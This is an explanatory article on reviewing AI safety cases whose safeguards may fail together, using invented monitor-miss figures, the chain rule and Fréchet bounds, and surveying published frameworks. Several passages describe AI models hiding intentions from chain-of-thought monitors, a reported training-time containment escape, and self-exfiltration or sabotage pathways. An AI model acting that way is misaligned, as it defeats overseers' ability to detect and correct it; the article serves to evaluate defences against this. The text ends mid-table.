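# Checking AI safety cases whose claims depend on one another

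## What a safety case claims and where probabilities enter

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases have been common in nuclear power and aviation for decades, and since 2024 AI developers and governments have been adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A case that relies on safeguards typically divides the risk into claims that a developer can test one at a time: users or the model itself seldom attempt anything prohibited, safeguards stop most of those attempts, and few of the rest do serious damage. Each claim has a rate, and the developer combines the rates, most obviously by multiplying them, into an estimate of the overall risk. Multiplying separately measured rates gives the wrong answer when failures tend to occur together.

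Safety cases inform decisions, usually about whether to build, deploy or license something. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in three stages. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator acts on the result. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

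### The parts of a case

Buhl and colleagues list objectives, arguments, evidence and scope as the four components of a safety case. The argument consists of claims, with the lower ones supporting the top claim. The diagram below shows an invented case in which a company wants to let an AI agent work in its customer database. The company runs two monitors, programs that read the agent's actions and block any that look like data theft.

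```
SCOPE: this model version, company staff only, both monitors on

  OBJECTIVE / TOP CLAIM: serious data theft is acceptably rare
    |
  ARGUMENT: serious theft requires an attempt, a miss by both
            monitors, and data that does harm once it is out
    |
    |-- CLAIM 1: attempts are rare
    |      EVIDENCE: logs of earlier use
    |-- CLAIM 2: the monitors stop most attempts
    |      EVIDENCE: tests with staged thefts
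    |-- CLAIM 3: few of the missed attempts do serious harm
           EVIDENCE: a survey of the data the agent can reach
```

The objective has to describe an outcome, not a procedure such as "the developer ran the standard tests", because a system can go through every standard test and still be dangerous. In a sample objective, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a probability of one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They offer the figure as an illustration and do not claim that a case built on it would be sound.

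The argument explains why the lower claims, taken together, establish the top one. It is the easiest part to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. In the diagram above, the same omission would hide the most contestable step of the case, which is deriving one figure for the risk from three separate rates.

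A safety case also depends on how its lower claims were chosen. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says that in conventional safety engineering, engineers first list the hazards and the pathways that lead to them, then often divide the argument into parts covering those hazards and the measures against each. The invented case covers one hazard and one pathway, theft through the monitored agent. If the agent could also leak data through a backup system that neither monitor watches, all three lower claims might be true and the top claim false, and no calculation on the three rates would reveal the missing pathway.

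The scope of a safety case specifies the system and its setting, including who has access and which safeguards are running, and states the assumptions on which the case depends. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt and equip the model; once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. Every rate in a safety case applies to a particular scope, so a miss rate (the share of attempts that a safeguard fails to stop) from tests with company staff may not hold once the public can use the system.

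Some cases need no miss rates because they argue that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence for this "inability argument" is mostly tests of dangerous capabilities. Buhl and colleagues regard it as the natural argument for the systems of 2024. For significantly more dangerous systems, they expect developers to argue that safeguards are effective, or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophe. Once a developer can no longer rule out the capability to cause serious harm, the case depends on the safeguards, and the reviewer has to ask how often they fail.

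### From nuclear plants to AI developers

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a wider change in which regulators stopped telling operators which design rules to follow and instead set goals, leaving operators to show how they met them. The theory was that the people who build and run a complex system know best how to make it safe. Other British industries followed after their own disasters: the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

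The evidence that safety cases work is weaker than their wide use suggests. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review warned that safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that industries have adopted it because it looks sensible rather than because of conclusive evidence that it works. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but this is weak evidence because practitioners rarely see how the same system would have fared without one.

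Researchers and companies had already applied safety cases to narrower AI systems, such as those that drive cars, before interest in safety cases for frontier AI grew in 2024. The paper by Buhl and colleagues and another by Clymer and colleagues were among the early work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, started a research programme on safety cases that year. It took its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard and noted that two developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already written something similar into their plans for high-capability models. AISI judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day, so it set out to produce "sketches" that spell out the arguments and evidence a full case would need. Anthropic has also published sketches, for a hypothetical model whose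 developers cannot rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or undermine its monitoring.

Specialists from older industries that use safety cases have objected that AI developers adopted only part of the method. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment, when the developer tests a finished model and reports finding nothing wrong. They say an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. The objection also applies to probability estimates, because someone who knows how two safeguards were built may know that they share a weakness that can't be seen in separate test totals.

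In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) continues, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover training but not deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, and described four layers of protection, so that if one fails the others help to prevent harm. It had changed its safeguards after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which it said showed the danger of relying on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone. Layering is common in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association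 of developers, lists limits on capability, training for good behaviour, misuse detection and access control among the measures in use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy", and how much safety this creates depends on how often the layers fail together.

### Two uses of probability

Probabilities in a safety case describe two different things, which reviewers need to distinguish. Some describe how often something happens, such as an agent attempting a theft in one session out of 10,000 or a monitor missing 5% of attempts. Others describe how sure someone is that a claim is true. For example, a reviewer might be 90% sure that the monitor misses no more than 5% of attempts (these figures are invented). The remaining 10% is the reviewer's doubt about that claim, not the monitor's miss rate.

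You can tell the two apart by asking what would change the number. A better monitor changes how often thefts get through, while more tests of the existing monitor change only how sure the reviewer can be about that frequency. Buhl and colleagues' outline separates the two by putting the yearly probability of a catastrophe in the objective and requiring the argument to state the developer's confidence in each claim and in the conclusion.

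The distinction is easy to overlook at very low rates. Nobody can observe a system for ten million years to check a probability of one in ten million per year, so the figure has to come from an argument that combines rates people can measure. We can be no more confident in the figure than we are in that argument. The problem described below is separate from the question of how doubt about the argument should change the figure, and it arises even when every measured rate is exactly right.

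### Two monitors and 1,000 attempts

Suppose the company in the diagram stages 1,000 theft attempts and runs both monitors on every one. Monitors A and B each miss 50 attempts. An alarm from either monitor stops an attempt, so a theft gets through only if both miss it. All these figures are invented, and the table shows four ways to get the same totals.

| Attempts, out of 1,000 | No shared misses | Independent | Some shared misses | All misses shared |
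|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by both monitors | 0 | 2.5 | 20 | 50 |
| Missed by A only | 50 | 47.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Missed by B only | 50 | 47.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Caught by both monitors | 900 | 902.5 | 920 | 950 |
| Share of A's misses that B also misses | 0% | 5% | 40% | 100% |

The column with 20 shared misses shows the basic terms of probability. A marginal rate is how often one event occurs, whatever else happens. Each monitor's marginal miss rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, in every column. The joint failure probability is how often both monitors fail on the same attempt, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. A conditional rate is how often one event occurs among the cases where another occurs. B missed 20 of the 50 attempts that A missed, so B's miss rate conditional on a miss by A is 40%.

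One rule connects the three, and it holds in every column:

P(A misses and B misses) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

The upright bar means "given that". With 20 shared misses, the rule correctly gives 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. Swapping the events on either side of the bar generally changes the probability. If B had missed a total of 200 attempts and shared the same 20 with A, B would still miss 40% of what A missed, but A would miss only 10% of what B missed.

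Two events are independent when knowing that one has occurred does not change the probability of the other. If the monitors' misses are independent, B misses 5% of the attempts that A missed, just as it misses 5% of all attempts. A developer can replace the conditional rate with the marginal one only if this holds. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.05 then gives 0.0025, or 2.5 shared misses per 1,000 attempts, averaged over many tests. A single test of two independent monitors might well show one shared miss or five.

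The totals don't show that the monitors are independent. The number of shared misses could be any whole number from 0 to 50. It can't exceed 50 because A missed only 50 attempts, and it could be 0 because all of B's misses could be among the 950 attempts that A caught. A general formula gives these limits for any pair of rates. The central problem in checking a safety case that relies on several safeguards is that the miss rate of each safeguard, however carefully measured, does not determine how often they all fail together.

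The number of misses the monitors share can change the decision. Say the company will accept the agent only if no more than 1% of attempts get past both monitors. The agent passes if the misses are independent, which gives a rate of 0.25%, but fails if the monitors share 20 misses, which gives 2%. It fails whenever they share more than 10, and readers can't tell whether they do from a report that gives only the two totals of 50.

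In the column with 20 shared misses, monitor B's 5% miss rate is an average over two very different groups. B misses 40% of the attempts that A missed and about 3% of those that A caught, a group 19 times as large. Multiplying the monitors' miss rates treats 5% as a fixed property of B that applies equally to both groups. Most of the attempts B catches are ones A would have stopped anyway, but the company bought B to catch the 50 that A missed.

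In this pattern, called positive dependence, one failure makes another more likely than its marginal rate suggests. One reason to expect it is that some thefts are harder to recognise than others. Another is that the monitors may rely on the same signal. OpenAI observes that a model is easier to monitor when it writes out its intention to cheat in its step-by-step reasoning. If both monitors read that reasoning, an agent that keeps its plan out of it deprives both of the same clue. Dependence can also be negative. If a developer trained B specifically on the attempts that A tends to miss, the number of shared misses could fall below 2.5.

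In this example, the company can count the attempts that both monitors missed, because both saw the same 1,000 attempts and the company recorded which ones each missed. A reviewer should ask for that count before accepting any product of the two miss rates. Often the count will not exist, because separate teams tested the safeguards on different attempts, or because nobody tried the second safeguard on the cases that defeated the first.

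## Writing the deployment claim as a chain of conditional claims

The top claim in the invented case, that serious data theft is acceptably rare, is too vague to check, because "rare" could mean once in a million sessions or once in the lifetime of the product. The first step in a review is to rewrite the claim in terms of an event that either happens or doesn't in some countable unit of use. For the customer-database agent, the claim could be that at most one session in a million includes an attempted theft by the agent that gets past both monitors and causes serious harm. An attempt that gets past the safeguards and causes serious harm is a consequential failure.

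The right unit for a rate depends on who might cause the harm and how. A session suits an agent that starts afresh with each task. An account is better for human misuse, because a determined person may keep trying across many sessions. A year suits a regulator, and Buhl and colleagues used it in their sample objective. A training run is the natural unit under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on training. Any of these will do if every rate in the case uses the same unit or the developer shows how to convert between units.

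### Three rates and their conditions

The probability of a consequential failure is a product of three rates:

P(attempt) × P(not stopped | attempt) × P(serious harm | attempt, not stopped)

This is the chain rule, which extends the rule for two monitors to any number of events. It holds exactly, whether or not the events are independent. To see why, suppose the company had a complete record of 10 million sessions, with the invented counts below.

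| Event | Sessions | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts a theft | 1,000 | all 10,000,000 sessions | 0.01% |
| The theft gets past both monitors | 20 | the 1,000 with an attempt | 2% |
| The theft causes serious harm | 5 | the 20 that got past | 25% |

Multiplying the rates gives 1,000/10,000,000 × 20/1,000 × 5/20. The 1,000s and the 20s cancel, leaving 5 consequential failures in 10 million sessions, which is half the permitted rate. They cancel only if the denominator of each later rate is the group counted in the numerator of the rate before it. The condition after the vertical bar names that group.

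Leaving out a condition can make a rate nearly meaningless. If one session in 10,000 contains a theft attempt, a monitor that never raises an alarm classifies 99.99% of sessions correctly but misses every attempt. Its error rate over all sessions therefore can't replace its miss rate on attempts.

The harm rate also needs its conditions, though leaving them out is harder to spot. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 attempts, or 5%, were aimed at data whose loss would do serious harm. If the developer used 5% instead of 25%, the estimate would fall to 1 failure in 10 million sessions, a fifth of the true figure. The two rates could differ this much if the agent took more care to hide the most harmful thefts. The company's evidence for its third claim was a survey of the data the agent can reach, which can't show which thefts get past the monitors.

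The same rule splits the combined miss rate into one rate per safeguard, as in the earlier test of monitors A and B. If the company adds a limit on how much data can leave at once, the reviewer needs to know how often that limit fails on attempts that both monitors missed. A test with 1,000 staged thefts would supply only 20 such attempts, and each further safeguard in the chain would be tested on fewer still.

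The rates may use different units. If the company counts attempts by session but tests its monitors on single actions, a 5% miss rate per action does not mean that 5% of thefts get through. The monitors have three chances to notice a theft that takes three visible actions, while an agent that makes ten separate tries in one session has ten chances to succeed. One way to align the rates is to count a session as "not stopped" if at least one attempt in it gets through.

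Converting a threshold to another unit can also make it look less strict. If the company runs 10 million sessions a year, a threshold of one failure in a million sessions permits an average of ten serious thefts a year. This conversion holds even if the thefts come in clusters, because averages add whether or not events are independent. The probability of at least one theft in a year does depend on clustering, so it can't be calculated from the average alone.

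### How safeguards change the attempts

All three rates must describe the system with its safeguards running. The company's evidence on attempts came from logs of earlier use, which may give the wrong rate if they predate the monitors. Safeguards can lower the rate, because people who know that the company bans accounts may not try, and a model that recognises monitoring may wait for a better moment. The rate can also go up, because a blocked user may rephrase the request and try again, or because the company gives more people access once it trusts its monitors.

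Safeguards also affect which attempts remain. In another invented example, the agent's users make 1,000 attempts at theft, of which 900 are clumsy and 100 skilled. The monitors miss 9 of the clumsy attempts and 11 of the skilled ones, or 2% of the total. The company then announces the monitors, and everyone who would have made a clumsy attempt gives up. Attempts fall by 90%, but the miss rate rises to 11%, although the monitors haven't changed. Successful thefts drop from 20 to 11. A developer who combined the new attempt rate with the old miss rate would report 2 successful thefts instead of 11.

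Training can have a similar effect on an AI system's own attempts. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. A model penalised for stating bad intentions might state them less often and still act on them. The developer would then record fewer attempts, and the monitors would miss more of the remaining attempts.

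### Failures that must coincide and routes that work alone

The chain so far describes redundant safeguards, where a theft gets through only if every safeguard fails. Other parts of a system have the opposite structure, where several routes lead to the same harm and one is enough. The multiplication rule already covers safeguards that must all fail. When one failure is enough, the formula is:

P(A fails or B fails) = P(A fails) + P(B fails) − P(A fails and B fails)

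The subtraction avoids counting shared failures twice. In the earlier test with 20 shared misses, 2% of attempts got past both monitors and 8% got past at least one. The risk is 2% if either monitor can block a theft on its own, but 8% if each monitor guards a separate exit and a thief can try both.

Wrongly assuming independence distorts the risk estimate more in the redundant structure. It would put the risk there at 0.25%, an eighth of the true figure, and the risk for separate routes at 9.75%, which is slightly too high. For separate routes, a reviewer can skip the subtraction and add the rates, which gives an upper bound on the risk whatever the dependence.

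Most real systems combine both structures. Suppose the agent can also steal data through the unmonitored backup system, which has only an access check. The figures below are invented.

```
SERIOUS THEFT IN A SESSION: either route is enough
  |
  |-- ROUTE 1, monitored agent: every step must happen
  |      attempt (0.01%) x A misses (5%) x B also misses (40%)
  |      x serious harm (25%)        =  5 per 10 million sessions
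  |
  |-- ROUTE 2, backup system: every step must happen
         attempt (0.001%) x access check fails (30%)
         x serious harm (50%)        = 15 per 10 million sessions
```

Each rate is conditional on the steps before it in the same route. The total is at most 20 per 10 million sessions, twice the permitted rate. Perfect monitors would still leave 15, so the company should work on the backup system next.

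A reviewer cannot tell from the word "layer" which structure applies. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, an OpenAI model got past its containment during training in September and reached the live internet, and the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes. In that case, monitoring was a redundant safeguard behind containment.

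The layers inside that monitoring system relate to one another differently. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first screen that sends an AI reviewer suspicious activity and a random 5% of what it has cleared. Frontier training runs and internal coding traffic skip the screen. For everything else, the reviewer never receives most of what the screen misses, so a miss at either stage is usually enough to let an attempt through. As an invented example, suppose the screen misses 5% of attempts and the reviewer clears 5% of those the screen flags. The random sample can recover at most 5% of the screen's misses, so at least 9.5% of attempts get through. Two fully redundant monitors with 5% miss rates would let through at most 5%.

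### Published cases that set out their conditions

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework in which a developer may choose to assign each claim a probability of being valid and then combine the probabilities, stating the conditions explicitly. If claims A and B must both hold, the combined probability is P(A | B) × P(B). If either claim is enough, it is 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]. Neither formula assumes that the claims are independent. These probabilities measure confidence in claims, so a reviewer should keep them separate from the frequencies of attempts and misses that the framework also uses.

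The framework divides a deployment into subsystems, such as an agent and the model that watches its output. The developer first estimates the risk that at least one subsystem causes a catastrophe by itself. Clymer and colleagues call it naive to calculate this risk as 1 − (1 − p)^n, which treats the n subsystems as independent, each with probability p of causing a catastrophe. One reason is that developers react to what they see. After one competent attempt by an AI system to copy itself out of the company, they would presumably watch all similar systems more closely, which would change the odds for later attempts.

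The authors replace the formula with a two-step chain for AI systems acting without a malicious user, under a developer that would withdraw all its systems after catching one clear attempt. The first step is the probability of at least one competent attempt during the deployment. The second is the probability, given such an attempt, that one succeeds before the developer catches any. Both probabilities apply to the whole deployment. The authors add that successive attempts are not independent, since a system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls.

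The framework has a separate step for risk from subsystems acting together. For example, many agents might launch cyberattacks at the same moment, so that one succeeds before the developer can respond. Estimates for single subsystems omit this risk, and no formula for combining them can account for it. The framework leaves the developer to supply the actual rates, so it gives a reviewer a sound structure but little help in judging how large the risk is.

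A more fully worked quantitative model comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds little to the risk of novices causing large-scale harm. The risk with the assistant in use is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the probability of success for someone who spends time *t* on an attempt, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral averages the success rate over these people. The full expression gives the expected damage per year. Subtracting the expected damage per year in a world without the assistant gives the risk the assistant adds.

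This model treats safeguards as delays. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a novice makes ten requests a day and needs 300 answers, which takes 30 days on an unprotected assistant. If getting around the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 90 as they would have had on day 30 with an unprotected assistant. Risk falls because fewer people persist for 90 days. The success rate is explicitly conditional on the time spent, and the developer estimates the extra time by hiring a red team to try to defeat the safeguards.

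The red team attacks the model's trained refusals and the filters on its inputs and outputs as one system, so the results already reflect any weaknesses these safeguards share, and there is no need to multiply their separate miss rates. Only account bans are handled separately, because constant bans would interrupt the test. Red-team members keep their accounts but are told when they would have lost them, and each simulated ban adds time to their score. A second team determines how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

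The authors assume that attempts are independent and that their number is fixed. They say that some of their six assumptions are false but that all can be made conservative. The fixed number is the assumption that most needs checking. An attempt counts only if someone spends more than two weeks on it, so safeguards that make people give up after three days would lower the number, and holding it fixed would overstate the risk. But a capable assistant might also attract people who would otherwise never have tried, and a fixed number leaves them out. The single figure for damage may also understate the risk, since the people who succeed despite the safeguards will be unusually persistent and may do more harm than average.

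Independence matters less than it might seem for the yearly average, but the success rate could change for everyone at once if somebody published a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks any request. Clymer and colleagues simulated this case. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, longer than the one month they allow the developer to respond. They describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, so the three-month figure illustrates the method and is not evidence about any actual assistant.

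### Published cases that rely on words

OpenAI names safeguards that correspond closely to the three rates. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* explains that alignment makes harmful actions less likely, monitoring detects them, and security measures limit what a system can reach or affect. Alignment therefore mainly affects the attempt rate, and monitoring mainly affects the miss rate. Security could affect either the miss rate or the harm rate, depending on whether an agent trapped in a sandbox counts as stopped. A developer has to decide this before measuring anything, or it may count the sandbox's effect in both rates.

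The September guidelines rest on the same three measures, with containment in place of security. Press accounts mention no failure rates, no conditions for such rates and no assumption of independence. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that several senior managers should review the safety case for a training run and that each should be able to veto it. The vetoes provide redundancy, because a flawed case gets through only if every manager misses the flaw. But the managers would all be reading the same document, so if one misses a flaw, the others may well miss it too.

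In its post of 18 November 2026 on four layers of protection, OpenAI says that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain, and more on alignment and system-level controls as models gain wider access. It judges at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient. Every rate in the chain is therefore also conditional on the stage, and a miss rate from training can't be assumed to hold in deployment. OpenAI's principle that other layers help if one fails is a qualitative claim about redundancy. It doesn't involve multiplying rates, so it is not grounds for saying that OpenAI assumes the layers fail independently.

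OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to specifying an event. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A reviewer can use this to identify what the last link of the chain must measure, though the definition gives no unit of exposure. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for several kinds of risk, but the framework describes capability in qualitative tiers and relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

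Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lays out the routes to harm in more detail. It assesses eight named pathways, including a model copying itself out of the company and a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and adds a heading for other pathways. Any one of these pathways could be enough to cause harm. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic wrote the total expected harm for its August report as a sum, with separate terms for the covered pathways, for pathways it had not thought of and for misalignment that someone engineers on purpose. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

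For each type of misalignment within the covered pathways, the post describes a product of three factors: how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would be expected to cause, and how likely that harm is to go unmitigated. Anthropic rates these factors in words, not numbers. It has observed known misalignment, so it rates this type as highly likely, but it rates the other two factors low. For unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, it rates the likelihood as very low and the chance that harm goes unmitigated as only "somewhat low". The mitigation factor therefore depends on the type of misalignment, as the chain rule requires.

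Such a product is hard to check when the risks are rated in words. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" between the two reports, and readers can't tell from this whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. Even an outside expert with access to unpublished material may find that the evidence doesn't justify the rating. METR evaluates AI models, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates research.

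Some of Anthropic's claims also serve as conditions for others. In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for its model Claude Opus 4.6, one claim covers the results of the alignment assessment, and the next is that the model could not have undermined that assessment. Good results mean much less if the second claim is false. The August report similarly relies on the claim that models are unlikely to be able to act covertly. The LessWrong post calls this the most important claim, because much of the rest of the report treats a lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it. If the claim is wrong, several factors rated low could all be higher.

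The clearest conditional chain in the August report concerns mitigation. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises it in four steps. A model that acts harmfully would probably do so many times. If it made many attempts, many would probably fall where Anthropic is monitoring. If many did, Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and if it detected one, it would probably mitigate the harm. Each step states its condition, so a reviewer knows which four probabilities to ask for. The reviewer needs them because a chain of likely steps can have an unlikely conclusion. If "probably" means 90% at every step, the whole chain holds 66% of the time, and if it means 80%, the chain holds 41% of the time. The 90% and 80% are invented, and the results are lower bounds on the chance that Anthropic stops the harm, since it might also do so in some way that the chain does not describe.

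## Checking the stated numbers with identities and bounds

Few safety cases give every conditional rate in the chain. Before asking for new tests, a reviewer can use arithmetic to check whether the rates a developer has given could all be true together, and how high the risk could be if they are.

### Limits from separate rates

In the test of monitors A and B, the number of shared misses could be anything from 0 to 50 per 1,000 attempts. The same limits exist for any two events with marginal rates *a* and *b*. The cases in which both occur are a subset of the cases in which A occurs and of those in which B occurs, so the joint rate can't exceed the smaller of *a* and *b*. For the lower limit, recall that P(A or B) = a + b − P(A and B). No probability exceeds 1, so P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Together these limits are the Fréchet bounds:

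max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

If two monitors each miss 5% of attempts, the lower limit on the share that both miss is zero. The lower limit is more useful to a reviewer when events are common. If each monitor catches 95% of attempts, for example, at least 90% of attempts are caught by both.

For *n* events with rates p₁ to pₙ, the bounds become:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all occur) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

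The lower limit follows from the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure rates. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026) traces the union bound to George Boole and credits Maurice Fréchet with showing that such limits are the best possible. Fréchet published his derivation in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935). "Best possible" means that each limit can occur with exactly the stated marginal rates, so no calculation from those rates alone can narrow the range.

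Without evidence about how redundant safeguards depend on one another, the bounds guarantee only that their joint miss rate is no higher than that of the best single safeguard. Ten monitors that each miss 5% could therefore jointly miss 5%, the same as one monitor alone. The bounds are still enough for a decision when one safeguard meets the limit by itself. If monitor B missed only 0.8%, the agent would meet the company's 1% limit however the misses overlapped.

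Some systems use a vote instead. Suppose the company adds monitor C and, to reduce false alarms, blocks an action only when at least two of the three monitors flag it. Each monitor misses 50 of 1,000 staged thefts (invented figures). A theft succeeds only if at least two monitors miss it, so the 150 total misses allow at most 75 successful thefts. This upper bound of 7.5% is higher than the 5% that any one monitor would let through by itself. If the monitors' misses were independent, about 0.7% of thefts would succeed.

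*Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) derives exact limits for "at least *k* of *n*" events, including when the rates are unequal. If a theft succeeds only when at least two of three monitors miss it, and the monitors missed 10, 20 and 100 thefts, halving the total gives a limit of 65 successful thefts. The exact limit is 30, because every successful theft must be missed by at least one of the two better monitors.

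### Testing a claimed conditional rate

Dividing the Fréchet bounds by *a* gives the possible range for a conditional rate:

max(0, a + b − 1) / a ≤ P(B | A) ≤ min(1, b / a)

Suppose monitor A misses 5% of attempts and monitor B misses 1%. B can then miss at most 20% of the attempts that A missed. If a developer reported 30%, both monitors would miss the same 1.5% of attempts, which is more than B misses in total. But when both monitors miss 5%, B could miss anywhere from 0% to 100% of the attempts that A missed, so this check can't detect a false claim of independence.

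A related check uses the law of total probability:

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)

The overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by group size, as with monitor B's 5% in the earlier test.

The same law applies to any set of groups that covers every case without overlap. If a developer reports a miss rate of 2% for staff, 4% for contractors and 5% overall, and nobody else uses the system, at least one figure is wrong, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the two group rates and can't be higher than both.

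A reviewer can also solve the equation for a rate that the developer left out. In the example where B supposedly missed 30% of A's misses, B's miss rate on the attempts A caught would have to be about −0.5%, which is impossible. The range for P(B | A) given above contains exactly the values that keep P(B | not A) between 0 and 1, so the two checks are equivalent.

Another identity catches conditional rates that someone has turned round:

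P(B | A) × P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B)

The rate at which A and B both miss an attempt equals A's miss rate times B's miss rate among A's misses. It also equals B's miss rate times A's miss rate among B's misses. So if B misses four times as many attempts as A, B's miss rate among A's misses must be four times A's miss rate among B's misses. A developer who reports 40% for both of these conditional rates has probably used one in place of the other.

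These identities are exact only when every rate describes the same cases. Suppose B's overall miss rate is 5%, while its reported rates on the two groups average 5.8%. If all the figures come from one set of 1,000 attempts, somebody has made an error, since rounding to the nearest tenth of a percent could not explain the gap. If they come from separate random samples of 1,000 attempts, chance could easily explain it, because a measured rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A reviewer therefore needs to know the counts behind the percentages and which tests used the same cases.

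Rates measured under two separate conditions may also place no limit on the rate when both conditions hold. *Probability bounds of logical expressions*, a tutorial for a software package described below, gives an example in which a hypothesis has probability 0.7 given one piece of evidence and 0.8 given another. Its probability given both could be anything from 0 to 1. Likewise, a monitor's miss rates on foreign-language attempts and on attempts spread over several messages don't limit its miss rate on attempts that are both. A developer has to test that combination directly or justify an assumption about it.

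### A harm rate that already includes the attempts

A developer can state every rate in a case correctly and still multiply two that should not be multiplied. Suppose the agent attempts a theft in 1 of 1,000 sessions, serious harm occurs in 1 of 100,000 sessions, and serious harm is possible only through an attempt. The diagram shows what these invented rates mean for 100 million sessions.

```
100,000,000 SESSIONS
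  |
  |-- 100,000 with an attempt
  |      |-- 1,000 with serious harm
  |      |-- 99,000 without serious harm
  |
  |-- 99,900,000 with no attempt, so no serious harm
```

A developer who multiplies the attempt rate by the harm rate, as if they were successive steps, gets 1/1,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 100 million. That predicts one harmful session per 100 million, when the harm rate implies 1,000. The harm rate is measured over all sessions, so it already reflects how rare attempts are, and multiplying by the attempt rate counts that rarity twice. The probability that a session includes an attempt that leads to serious harm is the harm rate, 1 in 100,000.

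The Fréchet bounds would not reveal this error, because they allow any joint rate from 0 to 1 in 100,000, and 1 in 100 million lies inside that range. The reviewer has to add the fact that serious harm requires an attempt, so one event is nested inside the other and the joint rate must equal the upper limit.

The two rates imply a harm rate per attempt of 1/100,000 divided by 1/1,000, or 1%. Suppose the safety case also claims that only 0.1% of attempts cause serious harm. Attempts would then account for only 100 of the 1,000 harmful sessions, leaving 900 unexplained. At least one of four claims must be false: the attempt rate, the overall harm rate, the harm rate per attempt, or the claim that harm requires an attempt. The calculation doesn't show which one. If harm doesn't require an attempt, the system has a route to harm that the case doesn't cover, like the unmonitored backup system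 in the earlier example.

A safety case can also count the monitors' effect twice. If the company counted harmful sessions while both monitors were running, its harm rate already reflects whatever they stopped. Multiplying that rate by a joint miss rate of 2% would make the risk look another 50 times smaller. A reviewer can catch both mistakes by checking each rate's denominator and which safeguards were active when it was measured. A per-session rate at the end of a chain of conditional rates is a warning sign.

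### When multiplication does little harm

Assuming independence without evidence is sometimes only a small error. Suppose the top claim needs three lower claims to hold, and they hold in 99%, 98% and 97% of cases (invented figures). In the worst case their failures never overlap, so at least one claim fails in 1% + 2% + 3% = 6% of cases and all three hold in 94%. Assuming independence gives 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 94.1%, which is about a tenth of a percentage point above the worst case.

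Now suppose the same percentages describe three redundant safeguards, so that an attempt gets through only if all three miss it.

| Probability of failure | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one failure is enough | 3% | 5.9% | 6% |
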